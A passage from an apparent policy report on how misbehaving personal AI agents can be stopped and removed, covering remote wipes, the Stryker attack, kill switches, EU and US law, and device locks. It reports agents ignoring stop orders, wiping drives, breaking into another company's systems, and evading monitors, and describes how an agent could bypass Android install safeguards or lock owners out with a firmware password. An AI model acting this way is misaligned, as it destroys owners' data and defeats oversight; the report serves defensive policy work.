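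Activation Lock may not have caused these falls. The city figures came from officials who had campaigned for the locks, and street crime might have fallen anyway. The best evidence that it did is a comparison with Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock at the time. In San Francisco, iPhone robberies fell by 38% in the first six months, while robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12%. A general drop in crime should have reduced both.

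But the same comparison suggests that some thieves switched brands. Suppose a city had 1,000 iPhone robberies and 500 Samsung robberies before the lock. If these changed by the same percentages as in San Francisco, the city would then have 620 iPhone robberies and 560 Samsung robberies. Total robberies would fall by 21%, about half the 38% fall for iPhones. Samsung phones were also becoming more popular, which would have increased thefts of them even if no thief had changed targets.

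The improvement didn't last everywhere. The Metropolitan Police recorded 28,609 phone thefts in London in 2020 and 80,588 in 2024. The pandemic kept people at home in 2020, which exaggerates the rise, but thefts were high in 2024 even though almost every phone had an account lock by then. Gangs were shipping stolen phones abroad, especially to China, and locked phones still have valuable parts. Thieves also pose as Apple in messages to owners to trick them into removing the lock.

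A lock tied to the owner's account can work on millions of phones, particularly when setup turns it on, and this is useful to someone with a misbehaving agent. Such a lock deters thieves by making stolen phones hard to sell, but it doesn't deter an agent in this way, because an agent doesn't lose money when a phone is hard to sell.

### Books, apps and certificates

Companies that sell software and e-books can often remove them after the sale. In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the publisher that had uploaded them didn't have the US rights. Amazon refunded the price, but customers were furious, and Jeff Bezos called the decision "stupid". One high school student kept his class notes but lost the text they referred to. He sued, and in the settlement Amazon agreed not to delete books from US customers' Kindles except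 in certain cases, such as a refund, a court order or a need to protect the device from harmful code.

Amazon had a legal reason to stop selling the books, but it could have done that by removing them from its shop. Deleting them from devices that people had already paid for went much further. An agent's maker could do more harm by deleting an installed copy of the agent, because the agent's folder may also hold the owner's work.

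Google used the same kind of power more successfully in March 2011, when it found more than 50 malicious apps in its Android store. It removed the apps from about 260,000 phones without waiting for the owners to act. But the malware, known as DroidDream, had used security flaws to gain full control of some phones, and deleting the apps didn't undo that, so Google also had to send out a security update. Criminals soon circulated an infected copy of the update.

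Apple usually removes a bad app from its store, which leaves installed copies in place. Steve Jobs confirmed in 2008 that the company could also disable apps on people's iPhones. In July 2019, Apple used a silent update to remove a small web server that the video-calling program Zoom had installed on Macs. The server is closer to what an agent leaves behind, because it stayed after people uninstalled Zoom and could reinstall the program. Few people objected to the removal, probably because hardly anyone knew about the server or wanted it.

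Apple can also revoke a developer's signing certificate, which shows who made a program. This is quick, but devices may then refuse to open every program signed with that certificate, including harmless ones. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had misused to distribute a data-gathering app. Facebook had signed its internal apps with the same certificate, so employees lost the ones they used for shuttle timetables and lunch menus. In October 2020, HP mistakenly asked Apple to revoke a certificate, and many people's printers stopped working with their Macs.

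Revocation would stop an agent such as OpenClaw only in some cases. Apple could block the signed Mac app, but OpenClaw's gateway can also run as a script inside Node, a general-purpose program that many other developers use. Blocking Node would break their software too.

### Police clean-ups

Police have sometimes removed malware from people's computers without asking the owners. Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, had infected more than 1.6 million computers by the time police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021. German police then used those servers to send the infected machines a file, which removed Emotet's start-up entries and shut it down on 25 April.

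The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. The three-month delay probably gave organisations time to look for that malware, but people at home may never have known they needed to. In November 2021, other criminals began reinstalling Emotet.

In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, spying malware used by hackers working for China, from about 4,258 computers in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained access to a server that the infected computers contacted for orders. The FBI used that server to send PlugX's built-in self-delete command. Agents first tested the command to confirm that it removed only PlugX and didn't collect anything from the computers. They had court warrants and asked internet providers to notify the owners afterwards.

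These were careful operations, and most of the owners would never have removed the malware themselves. But some versions of PlugX can hide on USB drives, so an infected drive left unplugged during the cleanup could later reinfect the computer.

Police would struggle to do the same with agents. Every computer infected with PlugX contacted a known server, and nobody had installed PlugX on purpose. OpenClaw owners run their own gateways, use different models and mostly want to keep their agents. The method might work for a case like the attack on Cline, which installed OpenClaw on computers whose owners hadn't chosen it, but some of those owners might have started using it.

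### The Stryker wipe

In March 2026, attackers apparently used Stryker's own management system against its staff. Stryker, an American company with 56,000 employees, makes surgical equipment and hospital beds. Handala, a hacking group that researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 of the company's systems, servers and phones.

The attackers appear to have used Intune to send a remote wipe to every connected device, according to an anonymous source quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) gives more detail, citing the news site BleepingComputer. It reports that the attackers took over one administrator's account, created a new account with the highest level of access, and then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC on 11 March.

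That is more than seven devices a second. It was the middle of the night in Michigan, where Stryker has its headquarters, so many employees would have been asleep. The figure of 80,000 is more believable than Handala's, which the attackers had good reason to exaggerate. 80,000 comes to about 1.4 devices per employee, which would fit a laptop for most people and a phone for some.

The attackers did use malware, contrary to the headline claim and to what Stryker first believed. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported on 23 March that they had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file couldn't spread to other machines. This is consistent with the account of the attackers wiping devices through Intune, because remote wipe is a normal feature that doesn't require malware.

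Personal phones were probably affected too. Some employees who had linked their own phones to Stryker's systems lost much of their data, according to The Record's *Medical device giant Stryker confirms cyberattack as employees say devices were wiped*. A poster in Australia, quoted in Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack*, wrote that people had lost all the personal data on devices they had enrolled. The poster also couldn't log in to many accounts because the phone had supplied the two-factor codes.

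Nobody has confirmed the posts, and there is no reliable count of the personal phones affected. An employee quoted in the Irish Examiner said that everyone with Outlook on a personal phone had lost everything on it. That is probably too broad, since having Outlook doesn't by itself put a phone under full management. The Australian account, which mentions enrolled devices, is much more consistent with how Intune works. Several people said Stryker had told them to uninstall Intune urgently, which suggests the company thought their phones were still at risk.

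These employees had agreed to device management so that they could read work email, and may not have realised that this allowed someone to erase their photos. A phone that an employer can wipe is a poor choice as the only clean device for recovering from an agent. Backup codes on paper would have let the Australian employee log in.

A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) advised organisations to give each administrator only the powers they need, use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and require a second administrator to approve wipes. Requiring a second approval would probably have slowed this attack but might not have stopped it, because someone who can create administrator accounts may be able to create the second administrator too.

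### When a model provider cuts off an agent

A model provider can cancel a key or suspend an account without access to the owner's device. This has the same limits as the owner cancelling a key, so an agent with a local or backup model can keep running.

Providers can act faster than most owners, but they don't know what the owner wanted. They see requests to the model, and a request to delete 500 emails may be what the owner asked for. They can also be wrong about who is responsible, as when OpenAI blocked the account of researchers whose agent had come across a file of bioweapon questions while looking for something else.

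Some cut-offs have had little to do with safety. In February 2026, subscribers to Google's AI plans reported that Google had restricted their accounts after they connected OpenClaw through Antigravity, the company's coding tool. Some said they received no warning. Google said that this use broke its terms and that the extra traffic was making the service worse for other customers. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, called the response draconian.

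Anthropic chose a milder approach in April. It stopped letting people run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions but let them continue if they paid for that use separately. Both companies had a fair commercial point, because a subscription priced for a person typing questions can lose money on an agent that runs all day. But owners whose agents stopped without notice couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a billing rule, a fault or a hijacking.

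A sudden cut-off can also leave a job half done. Suppose an agent is moving appointments to a new calendar by deleting the old entries and then adding the new ones. If the provider cancels the agent's key between the two steps, the appointments are gone. A careful agent would add the new entries first, but an owner can't count on that.

The danger of a lockout is greater when one company supplies the model, the mailbox and the phone's account. If the company suspends all three because of what an agent did, the owner loses the account they need to recover the others. A provider that suspects a runaway agent can usually block the agent's access to the model without suspending the owner's email.

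### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released AI Kill Switch for businesses. The feature blocks an agent's access to its models through a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). It was widely reported as a way to shut down rogue agents, but at release it could not yet end an agent on the device where it runs. CrowdStrike planned to add this but gave no date.

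CrowdStrike's press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), describes much broader controls than EconoTimes does. An administrator can end the agent, block it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network, which would deal with several problems that a model block leaves. However, CrowdStrike (2026) itself summarises the launch as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment, which supports EconoTimes' version.

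The feature available in November therefore has much the same limits as disconnecting a hosted agent from the internet. It would not affect an agent that can reach a model without going through the gateway.

Falcon Guardian, the product that contains the switch, has other controls that may be more useful. Administrators can list the agents allowed to run on a company computer, and the software blocks all others, SiliconANGLE reports. Such a list would have stopped an unexpected copy of OpenClaw from starting on a protected machine, even if no one had noticed it.

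Critics of the switch mostly agree that it is worth having but doubt people will press it in time. *CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch targets rogue AI agents* (Radauskas, 2026) reports experts' view that detection has to come first. Slashdot quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calling the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She said its value depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which systems it covers, and whether the attacker has also compromised the agent or the security software.

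Detection is difficult because a misbehaving agent uses the owner's normal access. CrowdStrike, which sells monitoring software, describes agents' behaviour as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". This is a reason to buy such software, but also to expect it to miss things. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each designed to be hard to spot. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that over ten trials, the monitors caught only eight of the attacks in every trial and never caught 20 of them. Ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch than attacks built to fool a monitor, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for a case like Yue's inbox.

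Someone also has to decide whether an alarm is real. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, so a 30-minute wait would have been short enough in that case. It would be far too long for an agent that can wipe a drive with one command.

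Kaushik's last condition matters because security software with enough power to stop any agent can also fail and crash the computer. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. To fix many of them, someone had to start the machine in safe mode or the recovery environment and delete a file by hand.

Scribner reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a different kind of switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. If somebody has copied the credentials, blocking them is more useful than blocking the model, provided that the online services involved check with MuleSoft.

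Ordinary owners have nothing like either product. They have to cancel the model key on one website, sign out email sessions on another and disconnect chat apps on a third. A good consumer version would be a single button on a phone that the agent has never used. It would cancel the agent's access to the model and to every connected account, and report which services had confirmed the cancellation. Much of the technology exists, since the big account providers already let people disconnect apps one at a time. The hard parts would be getting competing companies to support the same button and preventing a thief from using it.

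### Who should hold the button

The right person to stop an agent depends on what is going wrong and on whether anyone can reverse the action afterwards.

| Who holds it | What they can do well | Main danger | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Stop an agent for any reason | Doesn't notice, or can't log in | A route the agent can't reach |
| Employer | Protect company data on lost devices | Wipes personal files | Manage only the work apps |
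| Software or device vendor | Remove the same bad program from many devices | Deletes something people wanted | Only malicious software, with notice |
| Model provider | Stop a hosted model quickly | Cuts off innocent customers | Block the agent but leave email alone |
| State | Remove malware that nobody else will | Surveillance or political misuse | A warrant, testing and public disclosure |

The owner has the best claim to stop an agent over everyday problems, because only the owner knows whether it was supposed to delete a particular set of emails, for example. An owner's mistakes also do less harm. An owner who stops a harmless agent loses a little time and affects nobody else, while a vendor that makes the same mistake can stop a million agents at once.

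The argument against leaving recovery entirely to owners is that many won't act, as the long survival of the Conficker worm suggests. If a popular agent shipped with a harmful update, waiting for owners to hear about it could leave thousands of accounts open for months. Withdrawing the altered release of Cline from the download site did not help people who had already downloaded it. When an update is harmful, the vendor should be able to disable it remotely, as Google did with DroidDream. The vendor should leave the owner's files intact, explain what it did and offer a way to appeal.

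Some proposals would move control much further from the device's owner. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. This might help a government stop a dangerous model in a data centre, but it would be a bad choice for a personal laptop, because a lapsed licence or a stolen signing key could disable a working computer.

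Remote commands should be harder to issue when their effects are permanent, no matter who controls them. Blocking a model or locking a screen is easy to reverse, so one person should be able to do it quickly. Erasing a device is permanent if there is no backup, so that process can be slower. If Intune had limited Stryker's administrators to 100 wipes an hour, the three-hour attack would have erased about 300 devices instead of nearly 80,000. A company rarely needs to wipe more than 100 devices in an hour, and a second administrator could lift the limit when it does. On personal phones, even a ten-minute on-screen warning with a "cancel" button would give the owner a chance to stop the wipe. The button should require the owner's face or fingerprint so that a thief can't use it.

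## What vendors owe users under product and AI law

A misbehaving agent can destroy its owner's files, leave them with repair bills or lock them out of their email for a month. Whether the vendor was legally required to prevent that, or has to pay for it, depends on where the owner lives and whether the vendor makes money from the software.

Device owners have stronger rights in Europe than in the United States. From December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require makers of commercial software to let people remove their data completely. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, can make a manufacturer pay for private files that a defective product destroys. The EU AI Act requires a way to stop an AI system, but only in sensitive uses such as hiring. The United States has no federal equivalent, only bills aimed mainly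 at the most powerful models.

| Law or bill | Working stop | Clean removal | Help with recovery | Payment for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (main duties from 11 December 2027) | Not mentioned | Yes | Reset of the product | Not directly |
| Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 8 December 2026) | Not directly | Not directly | Cost of restoring data | Yes, for private data |
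| AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027) | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | No | No |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | Yes, for the most powerful systems | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| US SAFE AI Act (not law) | Emergency orders to developers | None reported | None reported | To third parties |

### Removing an agent under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Where the risks make it relevant, a product must let users "securely and easily remove on a permanent basis all data and settings". It must also allow a reset to its original state and come with instructions for taking it out of service safely.

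The removal rule should help with leftovers like the supposedly deleted keys that OX Security found. A commercial agent that kept such keys in 2028 would be hard to defend. But the rule doesn't clearly extend to tokens that other companies issued, so the owner would still have to cancel those one by one.

The reset applies only to the product, so resetting an agent doesn't undo a changed login password or bring back a deleted folder. The laptop's maker has a separate duty to provide a reset for the laptop, but that reset may erase the files the owner wanted to save.

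Some of the act's other requirements would help an owner after a hijacking. Products have to protect their programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised, keep their basic functions available after an incident, and record relevant activity unless the user opts out. A hijacked agent that could rewrite its own security settings would probably not meet the first requirement.

The act doesn't mention an emergency stop. It is a security law, and an agent can ignore its owner without any security flaw, as Summer Yue's did.

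One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report, within 24 hours, severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and must also notify affected users, according to IAPP's *EU CRA 101* (2025), a summary by a privacy professionals' association. This duty also covers products already on sale. It could warn owners early about a hijacked update, but a model that misunderstands a request wouldn't normally trigger a report.

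Most of the other duties won't apply to a product marketed before 11 December 2027 unless its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. A security fix usually doesn't count as a substantial modification, but a new feature can if it changes what the product is for or makes it riskier in a way the maker hadn't planned for. Agents gain new abilities so often that many older ones will probably come under the act fairly quickly.

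Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €50 million. Device owners don't receive the fines, but consumer groups can bring cases on their behalf.

### Free software and rented models

The main gap for owners of agents like OpenClaw is that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to open-source software that its makers don't monetise. Charging for the software makes a project commercial, and selling other services through it or requiring personal data for purposes such as advertising can too. Regular releases and financial support from companies don't make it commercial by themselves.

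Organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have some lighter duties, but authorities can't fine them for breaking the act. This sensibly protects volunteers, who may have no income from the project and no control over how people use it, but a free agent can delete as many of a laptop owner's files as a paid one.

A company that builds a free harness into a paid product can't use this exemption for its own product. It has to check the harness's security and deal with any flaws it finds. It also can't avoid the act by calling the product a beta forever, because the act lets companies release unfinished software only for as long as they need to test it.

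The model often falls outside the harness maker's duties as well. The act covers a remote service if the product's maker designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it to work. So the act covers the servers behind an assistant that a company sells with its own model. If an owner connects OpenClaw to an unrelated company's model, OpenClaw's makers aren't responsible under the act for that company's servers.

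### When a vendor has to pay

The Product Liability Directive is the best route to compensation, but it covers only products first marketed after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) Agents already in use fall under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a laptop or a company's servers, and it counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

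A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as correct use, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. According to the explanatory notes, a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that results. That description fits agents well, because a language model often produces actions that no programmer specified.

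A vendor is no less liable for a defect when an attacker exploits it. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that would be difficult with prompt injection because OpenClaw's own documentation describes it. It is harder to say whether an agent is defective just because it has a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. A vendor that confined its agent to one folder would have a much better defence than one that gave its agent access to the whole disk.

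Proof is also difficult for an ordinary person, who can't inspect the model and may have only the agent's account of what happened. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one seems likely but the case is too technical for the claimant to prove in full. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

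The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of restoring it, but excludes data used for work, even if the owner also used it privately. Neither a loss of privacy nor a purely financial loss is enough for a claim on its own. If an agent leaks someone's messages or locks them out of their email for 30 days, that person would have to rely on other laws.

Tassos, the photographer in Greece whose drive an agent wiped, would probably have had only a small claim even if the agent had reached the market after the new rules began. He had most of his files on another drive, and data that can be retrieved for free doesn't usually count as a loss. The directive would also exclude any missing photos he had used for work.

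People whose losses fall outside these rules have to use contract law or prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. They discussed problems such as how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system.

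### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the stop that a worried owner wants. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state, which is closer to a controlled shutdown than to cutting the power.

The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that in July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the rules start in 2028.

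Most personal assistants fall outside Article 14 because the act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, not by how much access they have. An agent with full control of a laptop could do its owner far more damage than a program that marks school exams, but only the exam program is listed as high-risk. Someone who used an agent to rank job applicants might bring it within the rules. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

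Lawmakers had good reasons to start with decisions about jobs and loans, since the people affected often didn't choose the system and can't switch it off. But a rule requiring a basic stop for consumer agents would be less demanding for vendors, because it wouldn't need the records and risk assessments that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It could require that the owner be able to end the current task and prevent the agent from starting again with one action that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

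### American bills and existing law

In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Department of Homeland Security officials could order a company to do this in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend.

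The bill isn't law, and it wouldn't do much for someone locked out of a laptop. It addresses threats to human life or the economy, so one family's missing photos wouldn't justify shutting down a model that millions of people use. Even if officials did shut the model down, the laptop's password would still be changed and its files would still be missing. The state phone kill-switch laws were more useful to individuals because they let owners lock their phones themselves.

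The SAFE AI Act is broader, but it is only a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

The limit to "third parties" is important because if Chris Boyd's agent spammed his contacts, they would qualify, but Boyd, who installed it, probably wouldn't. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October and which isn't law either, similarly focuses on third parties. It would make it easier for them to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

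Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). American device owners therefore have to rely on older consumer law, most of it state law.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Advertising an uninstaller as complete when it leaves working keys behind could well be deceptive. Individuals can't sue under the commission's main law, but state consumer laws often let them sue over similar conduct.

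Product liability is also mostly a matter of state law, and courts are still working out how it applies to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in a case about a teenager's death. But someone who has lost only files, money or time usually has a weaker claim, because courts often leave purely financial losses to the contract between the customer and the company.

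### Dividing responsibility

Four vendors may have contributed to an agent's mistake, and the user has usually made some choices too. It makes sense to hold each responsible for what they could have changed.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system maker | Permissions, separation between programs, recovery tools | A limit that the system promised but failed to enforce |
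| Harness maker | Default settings, stop command, memory, uninstaller | Unsafe defaults, a stop that fails, keys left behind |
| Model maker | How the model handles orders and hostile text | A model that readily ignores clear orders to stop |
| Add-on author | The add-on's code and instructions | Harmful or careless code |
| User | Access, backups, changes to the defaults | Removing a protection after a clear, specific warning |

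The harness maker is mainly responsible for providing a working stop control. The model maker should train the model to obey a stop order, but the harness can end the task even if the model doesn't obey. The operating system maker is responsible for the fallback, such as a Task Manager that the agent can't imitate or a recovery environment it can't alter.

European product law only partly follows this division. A company that sells an agent with a built-in model is liable for defects in either the harness or the model. The model's maker can be liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. But a harness maker doesn't become liable for a model just by letting users connect one or by recommending a brand.

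The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a model maker could also argue that it supplied only text and that the harness turned the text into a command. Courts haven't settled this question. The argument is weak if the model was sold specifically to operate computers, but stronger if the owner used a general chat model in a home-made harness, as Buck Shlegeris did.

Add-on authors will often be hard to hold responsible. Many give their work away, and the people who wrote the malicious skills on ClawHub are unlikely to respond to a claim. If a harness gives every add-on access to every key, its maker could share the blame when an add-on steals one. But the directive exempts free harnesses supplied outside commercial activity, so the device's owner may have nobody to claim from.

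### The user's share, and what licences exclude

There is a good case for making users responsible. They decide which files an agent can read, and only they know which of those files are irreplaceable. OpenClaw's creator has said that it isn't meant for beginners. If volunteers had to pay for every lost photo, many would stop publishing their work, and companies might respond by restricting what their products can do. Someone who wants an agent that can do anything on their computer has to accept some of the risk.

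But users make these choices from the options a vendor gives them. OpenClaw's defaults for a single owner include neither approval prompts nor a sandbox. Tassos had turned on Antigravity's Turbo mode himself, but a newcomer wouldn't gather from the name "Turbo" that they could lose a whole drive. Warnings also have limits, since people supervising a programming agent missed most of its hidden errors despite being warned that the automatic checks were incomplete.

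A vendor can often prevent a loss much more cheaply than its users can. Suppose 100,000 people use an agent, and each year one in 1,000 loses files that cost €500 to recover. Those losses total €50,000 a year. If the vendor could prevent most of them by spending €20,000 on a folder that keeps deleted files for 30 days, users would save more than that in the first year. If every user instead spent ten minutes reading a warning, it would take them nearly 17,000 hours in total, and some would still lose files.

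The fairest rule would make vendors responsible for what an agent can do with its normal settings, and users responsible for protections they knowingly remove. Under the directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for instance by not installing an update. It could perhaps do the same if someone gave an agent the administrator password after a clear warning. Not having a backup is more debatable as a fault, because so many people don't have one.

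Software licences usually put nearly all the risk on the user. The MIT licence, which OpenClaw and many other open-source projects use, provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any damage. Terms for paid services commonly cap the company's liability, sometimes at about the amount the customer has recently paid in fees. If the cap were a year's fees, someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $240.

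In Europe, a company can't use a liability disclaimer to avoid paying an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. A disclaimer in a non-commercial project's licence may still matter, because the directive doesn't apply to that project. In the United States, disclaimers are often enforceable against consumers, although state laws limit them in different ways.

### A family locked out of its photos

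Suppose the Novaks, who live in the EU, install a free open-source agent on their home computer in spring 2027. They connect it to a paid model released that January and ask it to free up disk space. The agent packs 40,000 photos into an encrypted archive with a long random password, then deletes the originals. When the harness shortens the conversation, the summary leaves out the password. The photos are still on the disk, but nobody can open them.

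The Novaks' phones hold copies of 10,000 of the photos. Another 2,000 are pictures that Mrs Novak took for her job as an estate agent, which the directive excludes. That leaves 28,000 private photos. They pay a recovery firm €900, and it restores about half of these from traces of the deleted originals.

The most obvious fault is in the harness, which discarded the only copy of the password. But the volunteers who publish it do so for free and make no money from it, so the directive doesn't apply to them. The Novaks' best target is the model's maker, which would probably reply that the model created a working archive and the harness lost the password. If the court agreed that the model wasn't defective, the Novaks would get nothing from either the maker or the volunteers.

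The family could argue that a safe model would have checked that they had the password before deleting the originals. They could also ask the court to order the company to produce its records of the session. If the court accepted their argument, the harness's part in the accident wouldn't reduce the amount the model's maker had to pay. The court might reduce that amount if the family had ignored a warning about letting the agent delete files without approval. If it reduced the award by a third, they would recover €600 of the recovery firm's bill.

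The company might also argue that the photos in the archive are intact and that the directive covers only destroyed or corrupted data. This defence would be weak because the agent deleted the originals and a file that nobody can ever open is little different from a destroyed one. It would be stronger if the photos were in an online account that the family could still recover. Compensation for the lost memories depends on national law, and the Novaks would probably get little or nothing.

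The Novaks would be in a much better position if they had bought a small computer with the same harness already installed. The company that sold it would be liable for defects in the harness, even though the volunteers who wrote it weren't. The Novaks would have one seller to claim from and wouldn't have to prove that the model was at fault.

An American family with the free harness would have fewer options. The harness's licence excludes liability, and the model company's terms might limit the family's claim to $240. They could bring a claim under a state consumer law or in small claims court, but the recovery firm's bill could easily be more than they got back. The SAFE AI Act probably wouldn't help the parents even if Congress passed it, because they chose to use the agent. A grandmother who had stored her own photos on the computer and never used the agent might have a better claim.

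## Right to repair and the locks that protect a device

A lock that stops an agent from replacing a phone's operating system, or a thief from reusing the phone, can also stop the owner or an independent repairer from restoring it. A phone can verify ownership only indirectly, by checking for something an owner should have, such as a password, a fingerprint or a finger on the power button.

Asking for a password stops most thieves, who have the phone but usually not the password. An agent may have the password but can't press a physical button, so requiring a button press stops most agents. An owner whose agent has changed the password is in the same position as a thief, holding the device without a working password.

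### Verified start-up and locked bootloaders

A phone starts in stages. Code built into the chip starts the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system. With verified start-up, each stage checks the digital signature of the next before running it. If someone has altered the system, the signature no longer matches, and the phone refuses to start or shows a warning. A locked bootloader normally accepts only systems that the phone's maker has signed.

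Verified start-up protects against an agent that tries to build itself into the operating system, where a factory reset might not remove it. It doesn't check the owner's files and settings, so it doesn't protect against a start-up entry or a poisoned memory file, which an agent is much more likely to leave behind.

The lock rarely causes trouble for an owner who wants to restore the original system. PCs have a similar check called Secure Boot, which accepts a Windows installation drive because Microsoft has signed the installer. The lock becomes a problem when the owner needs software the maker hasn't signed, such as a volunteer-made version of Android for a phone that no longer gets updates. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation laying down ecodesign requirements for smartphones* (2023), a draft of rules that now apply, describes changing a phone's operating system as impossible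 or extremely difficult for its owner.

Even when a maker allows unlocking, the owner often has to turn on a setting first. On many Android phones this setting is called "OEM unlocking", and someone who can't get past the lock screen can't reach it. Similarly, Intel Macs with Apple's T2 security chip won't start from an external drive by default, and changing this takes an administrator's password. The owner can still reinstall macOS over the internet.

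An agent could also use this kind of lock against the owner. Some business laptops let administrator software set a firmware password from inside Windows. An agent with administrator rights could set one and block the laptop from starting from a USB drive, which would prevent the kind of clean installation Ana used. She would then have to ask the maker for help and prove that she owned the laptop.

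### Parts pairing and account locks in the repair shop

Some locks apply to individual components. The European Union's phone repair rules (2023) use the term "serialised part" for a component with a unique code tied to one device. A replacement works fully only after someone uses software to pair it with the device, which most people call parts pairing.

Parts pairing matters to a locked-out owner mainly when the part is a fingerprint or face sensor. Stolen Device Protection requires a face or fingerprint scan before some account changes, so an owner whose replacement sensor isn't paired can fail the check.

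Pairing biometric sensors with a phone improves security, because a tampered sensor might approve the wrong person. But a phone can disable a suspicious sensor and still work for its owner. Around 2016, some iPhones stopped working entirely and displayed "error 53" when their owners updated the software after a repairer had replaced the home button. Apple first defended this as a security measure, then released an update that restored the phones with only the fingerprint reader turned off, which kept nearly all the protection and did owners far less harm.

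Account locks cause a different problem for repairers. A shop can replace a broken screen and reset the phone, then find that it requires a login nobody in the shop knows. The repairer can't solve this with tools or spare parts, so even a skilled one may be of little help to a locked-out owner.

### Limits on installing software

Google is adding a lock to certified Android phones that blocks apps by default unless their developers have verified their identity and registered the apps. The checks began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that they will start to spread worldwide in January 2027 and will apply to phones running Android 7 or newer.

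Over the following months, the rules will extend to every source of apps, including websites and open-source collections. Registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs, according to Google figures in Pogorelec (2026), *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID.

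An owner can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the advanced flow. The owner turns on a setting in the developer options, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They then confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Forsythe (2026) explains in *Android developer verification* that the restart cuts off a scammer who is watching the screen or talking on the phone, and that the wait gives the victim time to think.

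These steps make sense against a scammer who relies on panic, but they are weaker against an agent. An agent that can operate the screen could tap through the settings, and a day's wait would not deter it. The restart would interrupt it only until it started again. The final check is the main obstacle, but it accepts a PIN, which the agent may have learned.

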